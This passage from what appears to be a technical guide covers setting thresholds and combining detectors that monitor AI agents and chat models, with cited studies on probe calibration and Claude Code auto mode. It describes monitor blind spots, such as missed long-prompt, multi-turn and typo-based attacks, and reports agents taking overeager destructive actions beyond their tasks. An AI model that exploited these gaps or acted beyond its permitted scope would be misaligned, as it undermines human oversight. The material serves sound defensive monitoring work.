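An operator would certainly notice the collapse in which a detector suddenly flags 82% of harmless traffic, but could miss the one in which a detector stops catching failures. Failures make up so little of the traffic that missing them barely changes the number of flags. The linear probe raised fewer false alarms on very long prompts than on short ones, so it might even have seemed to improve.

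On very long prompts, the linear probe almost never flags and the MultiMax probe usually does, but a two-out-of-three vote can still work if the third detector does. Suppose the operator added a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 93.9% of the attacks in these prompts and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The result would in effect depend on Flash, so the vote would catch about 94% of attacks and flag at most 1.2% of harmless prompts, however the errors overlapped. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which missed 55% of these attacks, the vote would catch only about 45%.

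Like a change in length, spreading an attack over several turns of conversation can affect a probe's accuracy. The linear probe missed 63% of such attacks. A version that applied a moving average to the scores and kept the highest result missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Both versions had the same learned weights, so a small difference in how a probe combines its scores can determine whether it tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms.

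*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply changes a model's activations at the affected token, but that the effect fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads only that token can therefore fail even though the model still responds fluently, while a probe that reads a few tokens later gets activations that have settled. Several probes that read the same token could all fail on the same typo, even if their errors seemed independent on clean text.

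## Setting thresholds under a false-positive budget

An operator can set a detector's threshold by starting from a *false-positive budget*, the largest number or rate of false alarms they can handle.

### From capacity to threshold

When people read the alerts, their capacity determines the budget. In the running example, the calculation has four steps:

1. Reviewers can read 300 alerts a day.
2. Some alerts will be true. If the ensemble catches 60 failures a day, that leaves room for 240 false alarms.
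3. The agents take 999,900 harmless actions a day, so the false-positive rate can be at most 240 / 999,900, or 0.024%.
4. The operator scores a large sample of harmless actions and sets the threshold at the score that 0.024% of them exceed.

The second step is a guess because recall depends on the threshold, but the guess matters little when failures are rare. The allowed rate would be 0.02% if the ensemble caught every failure and 0.03% if it caught none.

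The AND rule for detectors A and B fits this budget, with 256 alerts a day if their errors are independent. The OR rule produces about 29,900, so it would need about 100 times as many reviewers.

The average number of alerts per day should be somewhat below capacity, because the daily count varies. If alerts arrived independently and averaged 256 a day, the count would exceed a capacity of 300 on about one day a year, but with an average of 300 it would do so on almost half of all days. Real alerts tend to cluster, so the operator needs a larger margin than independent alerts would require.

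Another option is to have reviewers read the 300 highest-scoring actions each day, whatever their scores. This keeps the workload constant, but the operator can't use it to block actions as they happen. Also, on a day with many failures, some would fall outside the top 300.

A fixed threshold also has to suit the detector. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models rate the severity of problems in 2,904 coding sessions on a scale from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent whose task was to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline. The reference rating for this session was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. An operator who replaces the model behind a detector therefore needs a new threshold, even if the new model ranks sessions better. A ten-point scale also allows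 only nine useful thresholds, and there may be none that gives a false-positive rate close to the budget. Averaging several models' ratings gives finer steps.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

A budget based on capacity takes no account of how much harm a miss does. If the operator can put a cost on each kind of error, they can work out the threshold from those costs instead. Let p be the probability that an item is a failure. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is better when:

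p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

In the running example, there are 3.6 harmless actions for every failure among those that both detectors flag, about 410 among those that only A flags, 1,400 among those that only B flags, and 160,000 among those that neither flags. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should flag everything that A flags and ignore flags from B alone, which would produce 10,079 alerts a day. An operator who uses the AND rule to stay under 300 alerts in effect treats a miss as no worse than 410 false alarms. If misses are worse than that, it would be worth hiring more reviewers or finding a cheaper way to respond to alerts.

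Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on borderline prompts, such as harmless cybersecurity questions, a weight of 2. They wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but could accept occasional ones on borderline prompts. The data they used to set thresholds contained no borderline prompts, so the weight of 2 affected only their comparison of the finished detectors.

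These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so one miss can count for more than one false alarm even though the false-positive rate has the larger weight. With weights of 50 on the false-positive rate and 5 on the miss rate, the best threshold is the score at which the likelihood ratio is 10. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a prompt at that threshold would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one, and one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one prompt in a million were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 100,000 false alarms.

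### Comparing detectors at equal review budgets

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared two detectors by how many failures each found for the same amount of reviewing. The failures were false successes, in which a customer-service agent claims to have done something it has not, such as issuing a refund that does not appear in the database. One detector was a small classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the transcripts. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted using the best of the language-model setups Advani tried.

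| Share of transcripts flagged | Classifier recall | Classifier precision | Language model recall | Language model precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The two detectors had different test sets. About 7% of the transcripts in the classifier's test set were failures, compared with nearly half in the language model's. When nearly half the transcripts are failures, even a perfect detector that flags 10% of transcripts would catch only about a fifth of the failures. The high failure rate also explains why the language model's precision looks respectable.

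False-positive rates allow a fairer comparison. At the 10% budget, the classifier caught 72% of failures with a false-positive rate of about 5%, while the language model caught 13% with a rate of about 8%. On the classifier's test set, the language model would probably have caught about 16% at that budget. The classifier was therefore better, at least on this benchmark. But the classifier relied on vocabulary specific to each kind of customer service, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

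Extra reviewing of the classifier's alerts also quickly becomes less productive. Among the first 5% of transcripts it flagged, 72% were failures, compared with 28% of the next 5% and 12% of the next 10%. An operator deciding whether to enlarge the budget should look at the precision of the additional alerts alone, because the average over all alerts overstates it.

### Dividing a budget under the OR rule

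When several detectors share a budget under the OR rule, the simplest approach is to give each an equal share. This keeps the combined false-positive rate within the budget because it can never exceed the sum of the individual rates. If the detectors often flag the same harmless actions, the combined rate will be lower than that sum. The operator can measure it on ordinary traffic and use the spare budget to lower the thresholds.

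An equal division may not catch the most failures. Suppose that one detector looks for data leaks and another for destructive commands, and that they catch the following numbers of failures a day:

| False alarms allowed | Leaks caught | Destructive commands caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 34 | 19 |
| 150 | 36 | 27 |
| 200 | 37 | 34 |

Splitting a budget of 200 false alarms equally between the leak detector and the command detector catches 34 + 19 = 53 failures. Giving 50 to the leak detector and 150 to the command detector catches 30 + 27 = 57. The leak detector catches more failures with its first 50 false alarms, but it gets the smaller share because its next 50 catch only 4 more, while raising the command detector's share from 100 to 150 catches 8 more.

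The operator should generally shift the false-positive budget between detectors until one more false alarm adds the same recall whichever detector gets it, counting only failures that no other detector catches. This requires a recall curve for each detector, and a curve based on a dozen labelled failures is too rough to justify fine adjustments. With so few labels, an equal split is a sensible default, perhaps with a larger share for the detector that looks for the most harmful failures.

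Adding detectors can reduce the number of failures caught within a fixed false-positive budget. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven detectors on 344 harmful requests that the monitored model answered in at least one wording. With each detector set to flag 1% of harmless chats, the best pair under the OR rule caught 236 of these requests, compared with 191 for the best single detector. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless chats, and the single detector caught 228 when allowed to flag the same share. When Karne held the pairs to a combined 1%, none beat the best single detector under the OR rule, and only one of the 21 pairs beat it when their scores were averaged, catching 211. All seven detectors together caught 160 within the same budget, because each needed a much higher threshold.

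### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

If a threshold is set at the score that 0.1% of a sample of harmless items exceed, its true false-positive rate can be higher than 0.1%. The sample may happen to contain unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method 1,000 times with a target of 5%, and the true false-positive rate was above the target about half the time.

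Their alternative is a form of *Neyman–Pearson classification*, which limits one error rate with high probability and then makes the other as low as possible. The operator sorts the scores of n harmless items that played no part in training the detector, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. For a target rate α, the probability that the true rate is too high is at most:

Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), for j from k to n

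This is the probability that the threshold is too low, which happens when at least k of the n scores fall in the lowest 1 − α fraction of all harmless scores. The operator chooses the smallest k that brings this probability down to an acceptable level, such as 5%.

The strictest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The formula then reduces to (1 − α)^n. To keep this at or below 5%, the operator needs at least 2,995 harmless items for a target of 0.1%, or 9,985 for a target of 0.03%. With fewer items, this method can't give the guarantee.

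The minimum sample is enough to keep the false-positive rate within budget, but it leaves much of the budget unused. The next table shows results for larger samples when the target is 0.1% with 95% confidence.

| Harmless items in sample | Sample items allowed above threshold | Average true false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% |

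A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which raises recall. A large sample is easy to collect when agents take a million actions a day, but the guarantee assumes the actions are independent. Since actions in the same session resemble one another, 3,000 actions from 30 sessions provide far less information than 3,000 actions from different sessions. The operator must also choose the detectors and their weights before looking at this sample. Trying many combinations on it and keeping the best would invalidate the guarantee.

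Other guarantees can require far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a general bound that adds √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) to the target rate, where n is the number of items and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 3,000 items and a δ of 5%, this adds 2.5 percentage points, so the bound is useless for a 0.1% target.

Tong and colleagues' method can also limit the miss rate, but it then needs labelled failures instead of harmless items. It would need at least 59 labelled failures to guarantee a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

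### Failures hidden in the harmless sample

A sample of live traffic may contain unnoticed failures. These tend to score high, which pushes the threshold up. The false-positive rate stays within budget, but recall falls.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how large the effect can be. Applied to AI oversight, suppose failures score 2 standard deviations higher than harmless items on average, and 15% of the supposedly harmless sample are really failures. A threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate would then give 0.6%, and recall would be 30% instead of 64%.

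Live traffic usually contains a much smaller share of failures, but their effect depends on how that share compares with the target rate. In the running example, 100,000 actions would include about ten failures. With a target of 0.1%, about 100 actions would lie above the threshold, so ten failures would make little difference. With a target of 0.02%, only about 20 actions would lie above it, and failures could make up almost half of them. This is a problem only if the budget covers false alarms alone. A budget for all alerts, such as the reviewers' limit of 300, should include the failures.

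Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, propose having people label the highest-scoring items in the sample, perhaps 50, and removing only the confirmed failures. Discarding all the top-scoring items would also remove harmless ones, which would make the threshold too low and the false-positive rate too high.

### When the traffic or the model changes

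A threshold's false-positive guarantee applies only to traffic like the sample used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to real users' harmless prompts. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the users' prompts, depending on the model it monitored. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts transferred better to another, though not perfectly. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a detector raised no false alarms on 192 calibration items for either of two models. When the types of request and source changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

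The rate can also turn out lower than planned. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of the public conversations in WildChat, but the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Their two later cascades refused 0.036% and 0.050%, though for the first cascade, the 0.1% setting applied only to its second detector running alone. All four figures include correct refusals, so the false-positive rates were lower still. Refusals may have been rarer in production because WildChat contains more provocative conversations than Anthropic's ordinary traffic. At these rates, the running example would produce 360 to 730 alerts a day, too many for its reviewers, but Anthropic's systems refuse automatically.

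Updating the monitored model can change the false-positive rate even if the traffic stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept activation probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model. The target false-positive rate was 1%. The actual rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.006, because the updates mostly moved the scores up or down without changing their order. An operator who monitored only this area would therefore have missed the changes in the false-positive rate.

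Fixing this requires no new labels. Shire and Kim stored the harmless prompts they had used for calibration, scored them again with the updated model and reset the threshold. In the nine tests where the problem was most common, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 4% of the target.

Stored prompts can also help explain a sudden rise in alerts. If the detector flags more of the stored prompts than before, its scores have shifted and the threshold needs resetting. If it flags the same share, the traffic has changed, possibly because the agents are misbehaving more often. Automatically resetting the threshold on each day's traffic would keep the number of alerts steady but could hide a real increase in failures.

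### False alarms over a session

A low rate per action adds up over a session, as when detector A's 1% became 63% over 100 actions. If false alarms are independent and each harmless action has a probability f of causing one, the probability of at least one in n actions is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, the probability of at least one false positive is 33% in a session of 100 actions and 87% in a session of 500, assuming false positives are independent. To keep that probability at 1% over 100 actions, the rate per action would have to be about 0.01%.

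Real false alarms are unlikely to be independent, so calibrating on whole sessions is safer. The operator can record the highest score in each harmless session and set the threshold on those scores, which accounts for false alarms that cluster within a session. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 1% per session with 95% confidence takes at least 299 harmless sessions, and they must be about as long as those in live use. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also uses one threshold throughout an output as it unfolds, and suggests a separate threshold for each step as future work.

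The other approach is to make each false alarm less disruptive. Anthropic notes that a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. Because auto mode lets the agent retry instead, a false alarm does little harm, and the cost rule allows a lower threshold. In the running example, auto mode's roughly 4,000 false alarms a day would overwhelm the reviewers, but each one only requires an agent to retry.

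False alarms can still stop a session, because auto mode turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if no user is available. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, three independent false alarms in a row would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions of 100 actions. But after a false alarm, an agent may well retry with a similar action, which makes another false alarm more likely. If each retry had a 30% chance of being blocked, about 3.5% of those sessions would reach three blocks in a row. The limit of 20 matters mainly in very long sessions, because reaching it takes an average of 5,000 harmless actions.

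## Fitting an ensemble with few or no labelled failures

An operator can set a threshold using only harmless traffic, which is plentiful. Deciding which detectors to combine and how to weight them takes information about failures, and an operator may have only ten or twenty labelled examples. With so few, equal weights or a fixed rule often do as well as anything learned from the data.

### Why learned weights overfit

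When labels are few, the weights that logistic regression learns partly reflect accidents of the sample, a problem called *overfitting*. For example, an ensemble of 20 detectors with continuous scores might be fitted to ten labelled failures and ten labelled harmless actions. Some set of weights will separate the two groups perfectly even if every score is random noise, because there are as many weights as actions. The fitted ensemble would show 100% recall and no false alarms on those 20 actions whether or not the detectors work.

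The next table shows how much overfitting can reduce recall on new failures. The 20 detectors are conditionally independent, their scores are normally distributed, and the ensemble flags 0.1% of harmless actions. In the first case, failures raise every detector's score by an average of 0.5 standard deviations. In the second, they raise ten of the scores by 0.7 and the other ten by 0.1. The operator sets each detector's weight to its average score on the labelled failures minus its average score on harmless actions.

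| Weights | Recall, equally good detectors | Recall, unequal detectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | 20% | 10% |
| Learned from 10 failures | 12% | 12% |
| Learned from 10 failures, then moved halfway to their average | 17% | 14% |
| Learned from 50 failures | 17% | 17% |
| Best possible | 20% | 20% |

When the detectors are equally good, weights learned from ten labelled failures give two fifths less recall than equal weights. When half the detectors are nearly useless, equal weights perform poorly, and the learned weights are only slightly better.

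The third row uses *regularisation*, which pulls learned weights towards a fixed value such as zero or their common average. It has somewhat lower recall in the first case and beats both alternatives in the second. The best strength for the pull depends on how much the detectors really differ, which is also hard to estimate from ten failures.

Overfitting is much less of a problem with two detectors. In the earlier example of two equally good detectors, weights learned from ten failures would usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Recall stays above 37% in that range, compared with 39.7% for the best weights.

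### Evidence from small labelled sets

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining detectors with about ten labelled examples. For each of 26 design tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 small checking programs, such as one that checks whether a bedroom has identical nightstands placed symmetrically. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The Weaver method also learns from unlabelled examples.

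| Method | Room designs | Poster designs | Tasks where it was best or tied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal votes | 0.79 | 0.62 | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Best single program on the labelled examples | 0.79 | 0.74 | 5 |
| Weaver | 0.84 | 0.79 | 18 |

Logistic regression was the worst method on nine tasks, and the best single program was the worst on eight. Increasing the labelled examples to 50 did not reliably help. Equal voting gave steadier results on most tasks but failed badly on a few. On two poster tasks it scored 0.06 and 0.20, while logistic regression scored 0.93 and 0.95. Many of the programs had low recall on such tasks, and majority voting makes low recall worse. An operator can avoid this by requiring less than a majority of votes, which doesn't involve learning any weights.

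Weaver's lead may come partly from starting with better programs. Zhang and colleagues used the labelled examples to remove weak programs before running Weaver, and they describe this filter only for Weaver. When they used four language models as detectors instead of the programs, Weaver did no better than equal votes in any of four comparisons, and on room designs it scored about half as much when the models read a text description of the layout.

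Equal weights also did better in a larger test when labels were very scarce. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had a language model answer each exam question 100 times and used 33 detectors to pick a correct answer. With labels for every question, learned weights beat equal weights by up to 11 percentage points. With labels for 1% of questions, logistic regression picked a correct answer on 70.5% of problems in one mathematics benchmark. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, analysed the same data and found that equal weights reached 92.4%.

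One per cent of that benchmark is five questions, which provide 500 labelled answers. But answers to the same question resemble one another, as actions in the same session do, so these 500 contain much less information than 500 answers to different questions would.

Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression fitted with labels for 5% of questions beat equal weights on all five benchmarks when the larger of two models wrote the answers, but did worse on four of the five when the smaller model wrote them.

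### Choosing the best of many rules

An operator who tries many rules and keeps the best can be misled even if none of the rules has weights to fit. Suppose that 100 rules each have a true recall of 70%, and the operator tests all of them on the same 20 failures. Any one rule has a 3.5% chance of catching at least 18. If the rules' results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

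1 − (1 − 0.035)^100 = 97%

Because of *selection bias*, the operator would almost certainly find a rule that appears to have 90% recall or more but would catch only 70% of new failures. The operator can also miss a rule that really is better. If one of the 100 rules had a true recall of 80%, it would have only a 21% chance of catching 18 or more failures.

Reaching 100 rules is easy, since three detectors with five possible thresholds each give 125 combinations. Rules built from the same detectors tend to catch the same failures, so the bias is smaller than for independent rules. But even ten independent rules would have a 30% chance of including one that appears to have at least 90% recall. Having more failures reduces the bias a lot. With 200, the best of 100 independent rules would typically appear to have about 78% recall.

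The remedy is to choose the rule on one set of failures and test it on another. An operator with 40 failures could use 20 for each. The second set gives a fair estimate only once, because an operator who dislikes the result and tries another rule is then using that set to choose a rule too. Failures from the same session or incident should go into the same set, since near-copies in both sets would make the test too easy. Splitting leaves fewer failures for each purpose, which is a good reason to consider only a few rules.

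Kramár and colleagues followed this approach when training probes for Gemini. They trained each design from 100 random sets of starting weights, kept the version with the lowest error on validation data and measured it on separate test data. The chosen version had a weighted test error 0.8 percentage points lower on average (median 0.3) than the version ranked in the middle on validation data. The choice of design mattered far more. The middle-ranked version of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for that of the simple linear probe.

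For many designs, another of the 100 versions did much better on the test data than the chosen one. Reporting that version's error would have been the same mistake as reporting the best of 100 rules. Some of the difference may also come from the validation data, which had only short prompts, while the test data included very long prompts and multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might lead to better choices.

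Anthropic used the same 52 real overeager actions to tune auto mode's quick filter, to compare inputs for the model, and to measure the published miss rate of 17%. That rate may therefore be slightly optimistic. Showing the model only the agent's tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the model then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the users' messages as well. The bias is probably small, because Anthropic describes only a few alternatives and did not choose the one that missed least.

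### Learning from agreement

Some methods estimate detectors' error rates from how often the detectors agree, without any labels. The best-known one dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate clinicians' error rates without knowing the patients' true condition. For detectors, it works like this:

1. Use the majority verdict as a first guess about whether each item is a failure.
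2. Treat these guesses as labels, and calculate the base rate and each detector's recall and false-positive rate.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to recalculate the probability that each item is a failure, assuming that the detectors are conditionally independent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The third step gives more weight to detectors that usually agree with the others. This makes sense if the detectors are conditionally independent, because their verdicts can then be related only through the true state of the item. On traffic with base rate b, the covariance of two detectors' verdicts is:

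covariance (A, B) = b × (1 − b) × (r_A − f_A) × (r_B − f_B)

The difference between recall and false-positive rate, r − f, measures how well a detector separates failures from harmless items. Two detectors give one equation with two unknown differences, but a third detector, C, makes the problem solvable:

covariance (A, B) × covariance (A, C) / covariance (B, C) = b × (1 − b) × (r_A − f_A)²

The operator can calculate the left side from unlabelled traffic. To find r_A and f_A separately, the operator also needs the base rate, which can come from a few labels or from the covariance of three detectors at once. The pairwise covariances would be the same if every detector were as far below chance as it is now above it, so these methods assume that most detectors are better than chance.

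### Weaver and FUSE

Two recent methods apply this idea to language models. Both are meant to pick a correct answer from many attempts at the same question, so their detectors, called verifiers, flag correct answers instead of failures.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, uses a small labelled set, typically 1% of the questions, to estimate the share of correct answers and to turn each verifier's scores into yes/no verdicts. It then removes verifiers whose verdicts are almost all yes or almost all no. It estimates the remaining verifiers' error rates by finding the values that best reproduce how often each verifier's verdict is yes and how often each pair agrees. Finally, it combines the verdicts using Bayes' theorem, assuming they are conditionally independent, and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

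Much of the gain comes from the preparation. In one comparison, removing verifiers with extreme verdicts raised Weaver's average from 79.4%, with every verifier kept, to 85.2%. But no single removal rule was best on all four benchmarks, so choosing a rule by its benchmark result would introduce selection bias.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between verifiers' scores. But Lee and colleagues separated correct from incorrect answers and found large correlations among some of the same verifiers, some positive and some negative, which can cancel out in an average. A 2015 method that also assumes independence did worse than equal weights in seven of ten tests on these data.

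Lee and colleagues designed FUSE to cope better with dependence and to need no labels at all. It has four main steps:

1. Choose a threshold for each verifier so that the verdicts look as independent as possible. If any three verifiers are conditionally independent, dividing their three-way covariance by the covariance of two of them gives a value that depends only on the third. FUSE looks for thresholds that make these values as consistent as possible.
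2. Estimate the share of correct answers and each verifier's error rates from the covariances, and remove verifiers that appear to be worse than chance.
3. Use every group of three verifiers to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, then average these estimates.
4. Treat the averages as provisional labels and fit a logistic regression to the original scores.

The check in the first step can detect dependence, but verifiers that pass it may still be dependent. FUSE assumes only that any three of the verifiers are independent, not that all of them are independent at once.

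The next table averages the published results over five benchmarks, with answers from two sizes of Llama model.

| Method | Questions labelled | Correct picks, larger model | Correct picks, smaller model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First answer | None | 63.1% | 43.4% |
| Equal weights | None | 77.9% | 60.1% |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 82.7% | 60.8% |
| Weaver | 5% | 81.8% | 64.3% |
| FUSE | None | 81.9% | 64.4% |

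FUSE beat equal weights in all ten tests behind these averages, by 0.4 to 8.7 percentage points. Its advantage was smaller or absent on two harder sets of questions. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE picked a correct answer 54.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for equal weights and 52.1% for taking the first answer. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlists, FUSE and equal weights both reached 63.8%. Equal weights are close to ideal when verifiers are about equally good and nearly independent, as they were on the shortlist problems.

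### Unlabelled fitting when failures are rare

In the main benchmarks for Weaver and FUSE, between 28% and 83% of answers were correct, so correct and incorrect answers were both common. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver struggled on a harder mathematics benchmark where few answers were correct. About 10% of the smaller Llama model's answers were correct on that benchmark, which is still a thousand times the base rate in the running example.

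Low base rates are a problem for these methods because they shrink the covariance between detectors' verdicts. On a test set that was half failures, the covariance of detector A's and B's verdicts would be 0.13. In the running example it is 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.79 × 0.68, or about 0.00005. If A and B are conditionally independent, they both flag 256 actions a day. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both flag 202, so everything these methods could learn about A and B comes from the 54 extra actions a day that both flag.

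A correlation of only 0.4% between the detectors' false alarms would add another 54 agreements, and a still modest correlation of 10% would add about 1,400. Without labels, the operator cannot tell these agreements from the ones that failures cause. If both detectors tended to flag harmless database migrations, for example, the method could treat migrations as the failures and give the most weight to the detectors that flag them most often.

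Collecting more traffic would not solve this. The standard error of the covariance is about 25% of its value after one day of traffic and about 5% after a month. But the method would still attribute the effect of shared false alarms to failures, however precisely the covariance was measured.

Other steps also become unreliable. Weaver needs an estimate of the base rate, which a small labelled sample cannot provide when failures are this rare. FUSE's independence check divides by pairwise covariances, so its results become unstable when these are close to zero. Lee and colleagues already set a minimum for the divisor to keep the calculation stable.

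These methods might work better on traffic that other detectors have already filtered. Of the 256 actions a day that A and B both flag, 22% are failures, close to the lowest share in the main benchmarks. An operator could run at least three more detectors on those actions and estimate their error rates from how often they agree. Those rates would apply only to failures that A and B both catch. The published tests of Weaver and FUSE don't cover this use.

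### Made-up failures as substitutes

Made-up failures can provide thousands of labelled examples, but results on them can differ greatly from results on real ones. Three tests of Claude Code's auto mode produced very different miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

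The first two results come from Anthropic. If auto mode's true miss rate on real actions were 5.7%, it would miss nine or more out of 52 by chance less than once in 200 tries, so the real actions and the synthetic leaks almost certainly differ in difficulty. The leaks included sending sensitive data to outside websites, pushing code to untrusted repositories and hiding passwords in web addresses. Many were disguised, which made them harder to recognise. Most of the real misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent, so the disguised leaks were hard in a different way from the real actions.

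The third result is from Ji and colleagues, who independently tested auto mode in April 2026. The maintenance tasks they used were deleting code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how specific the request was, how many targets it might cover and how risky the environment was. The permitted and forbidden targets had very similar names. For instance, a user might ask the agent to cancel old jobs for one support ticket while a nearly identical job belonged to someone else. An action counted as dangerous if it affected anything outside the permitted set.

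Auto mode was ill-equipped to apply this standard because its model does not receive tool output, which may be the only evidence of who owns a job. Also, 49 of the 78 misses on stored files were edits to project files, which are not sent to the model.

The 81% average miss rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The miss rate was 53% for cancelling jobs and 93% for deleting stored files, and the stored-file tasks supplied 84 of the 142 dangerous actions. Dangerous actions made up 56% of all actions tested, far more than in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Changing all six disputed labels would have moved the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the high rate.

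The 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but it does reveal weaknesses that the synthetic leaks could not. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a different weakness. Auto mode allowed two commands that users had explicitly requested but that had harmful side effects. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. Judging consent more carefully would not catch these cases, because the users did ask for the commands. The proposed remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the detector what changed.

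Synthetic failures are most useful for training detectors and finding gaps like these. They are riskier for choosing weights, because an ensemble fitted to disguised data leaks will favour detectors that recognise disguises over detectors that judge consent well. Even a small set of real failures can guard against this. Fifty-two real failures are too few to fit many weights, but they were enough to show that a 5.7% miss rate on synthetic leaks did not hold for real actions.

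## Confidence intervals from small samples

Auto mode's published miss rate of 17% comes from 52 real overeager actions, and a different 52 would probably have given a different figure. A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. The "95%" in a 95% interval means that if many operators each tested the same detector on a fresh random sample of failures, about 95% of their intervals would contain its true recall. Statisticians call this share the method's *coverage*.

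Because recall is one minus the miss rate, an interval for the miss rate also gives one for recall. Both intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. If the test set leaves out failures that nobody noticed, or if the operator picked the ensemble because it did well on that set, even a narrow interval can be centered on the wrong value.

### Why the textbook formula fails

The usual formula for an observed rate p̂ in n cases is:

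p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

The 95% Wald interval assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve around the true rate, and it estimates the width of that curve from the observed rate, p̂. Both steps are inaccurate when misses are few. For one miss in 20 failures, the formula gives a miss rate between −5% and 15%. For no misses in 20, it gives exactly 0%, even though a detector that sometimes misses could catch all 20.

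More data does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the formula's coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the upper limit for a sample with exactly one event is about 2.96 divided by the number of cases, which falls just below 0.5% at 592. The intervals from all such samples, about 15% of the total, then exclude the true rate. An operator measuring a false-positive rate of 0.5% on several hundred harmless actions could easily run into this problem.

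Textbooks often allow the formula once the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least five. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under that rule, even in very large samples.

### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval* keeps the bell curve but calculates its width from each candidate true rate p instead of from p̂. It contains every p that satisfies:

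|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z² / 2n ± z × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n)

The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width when there are no misses.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For 9 misses in 52, its upper end is the miss rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of nine or fewer misses, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of nine or more. Across repeated samples, the interval contains the true miss rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

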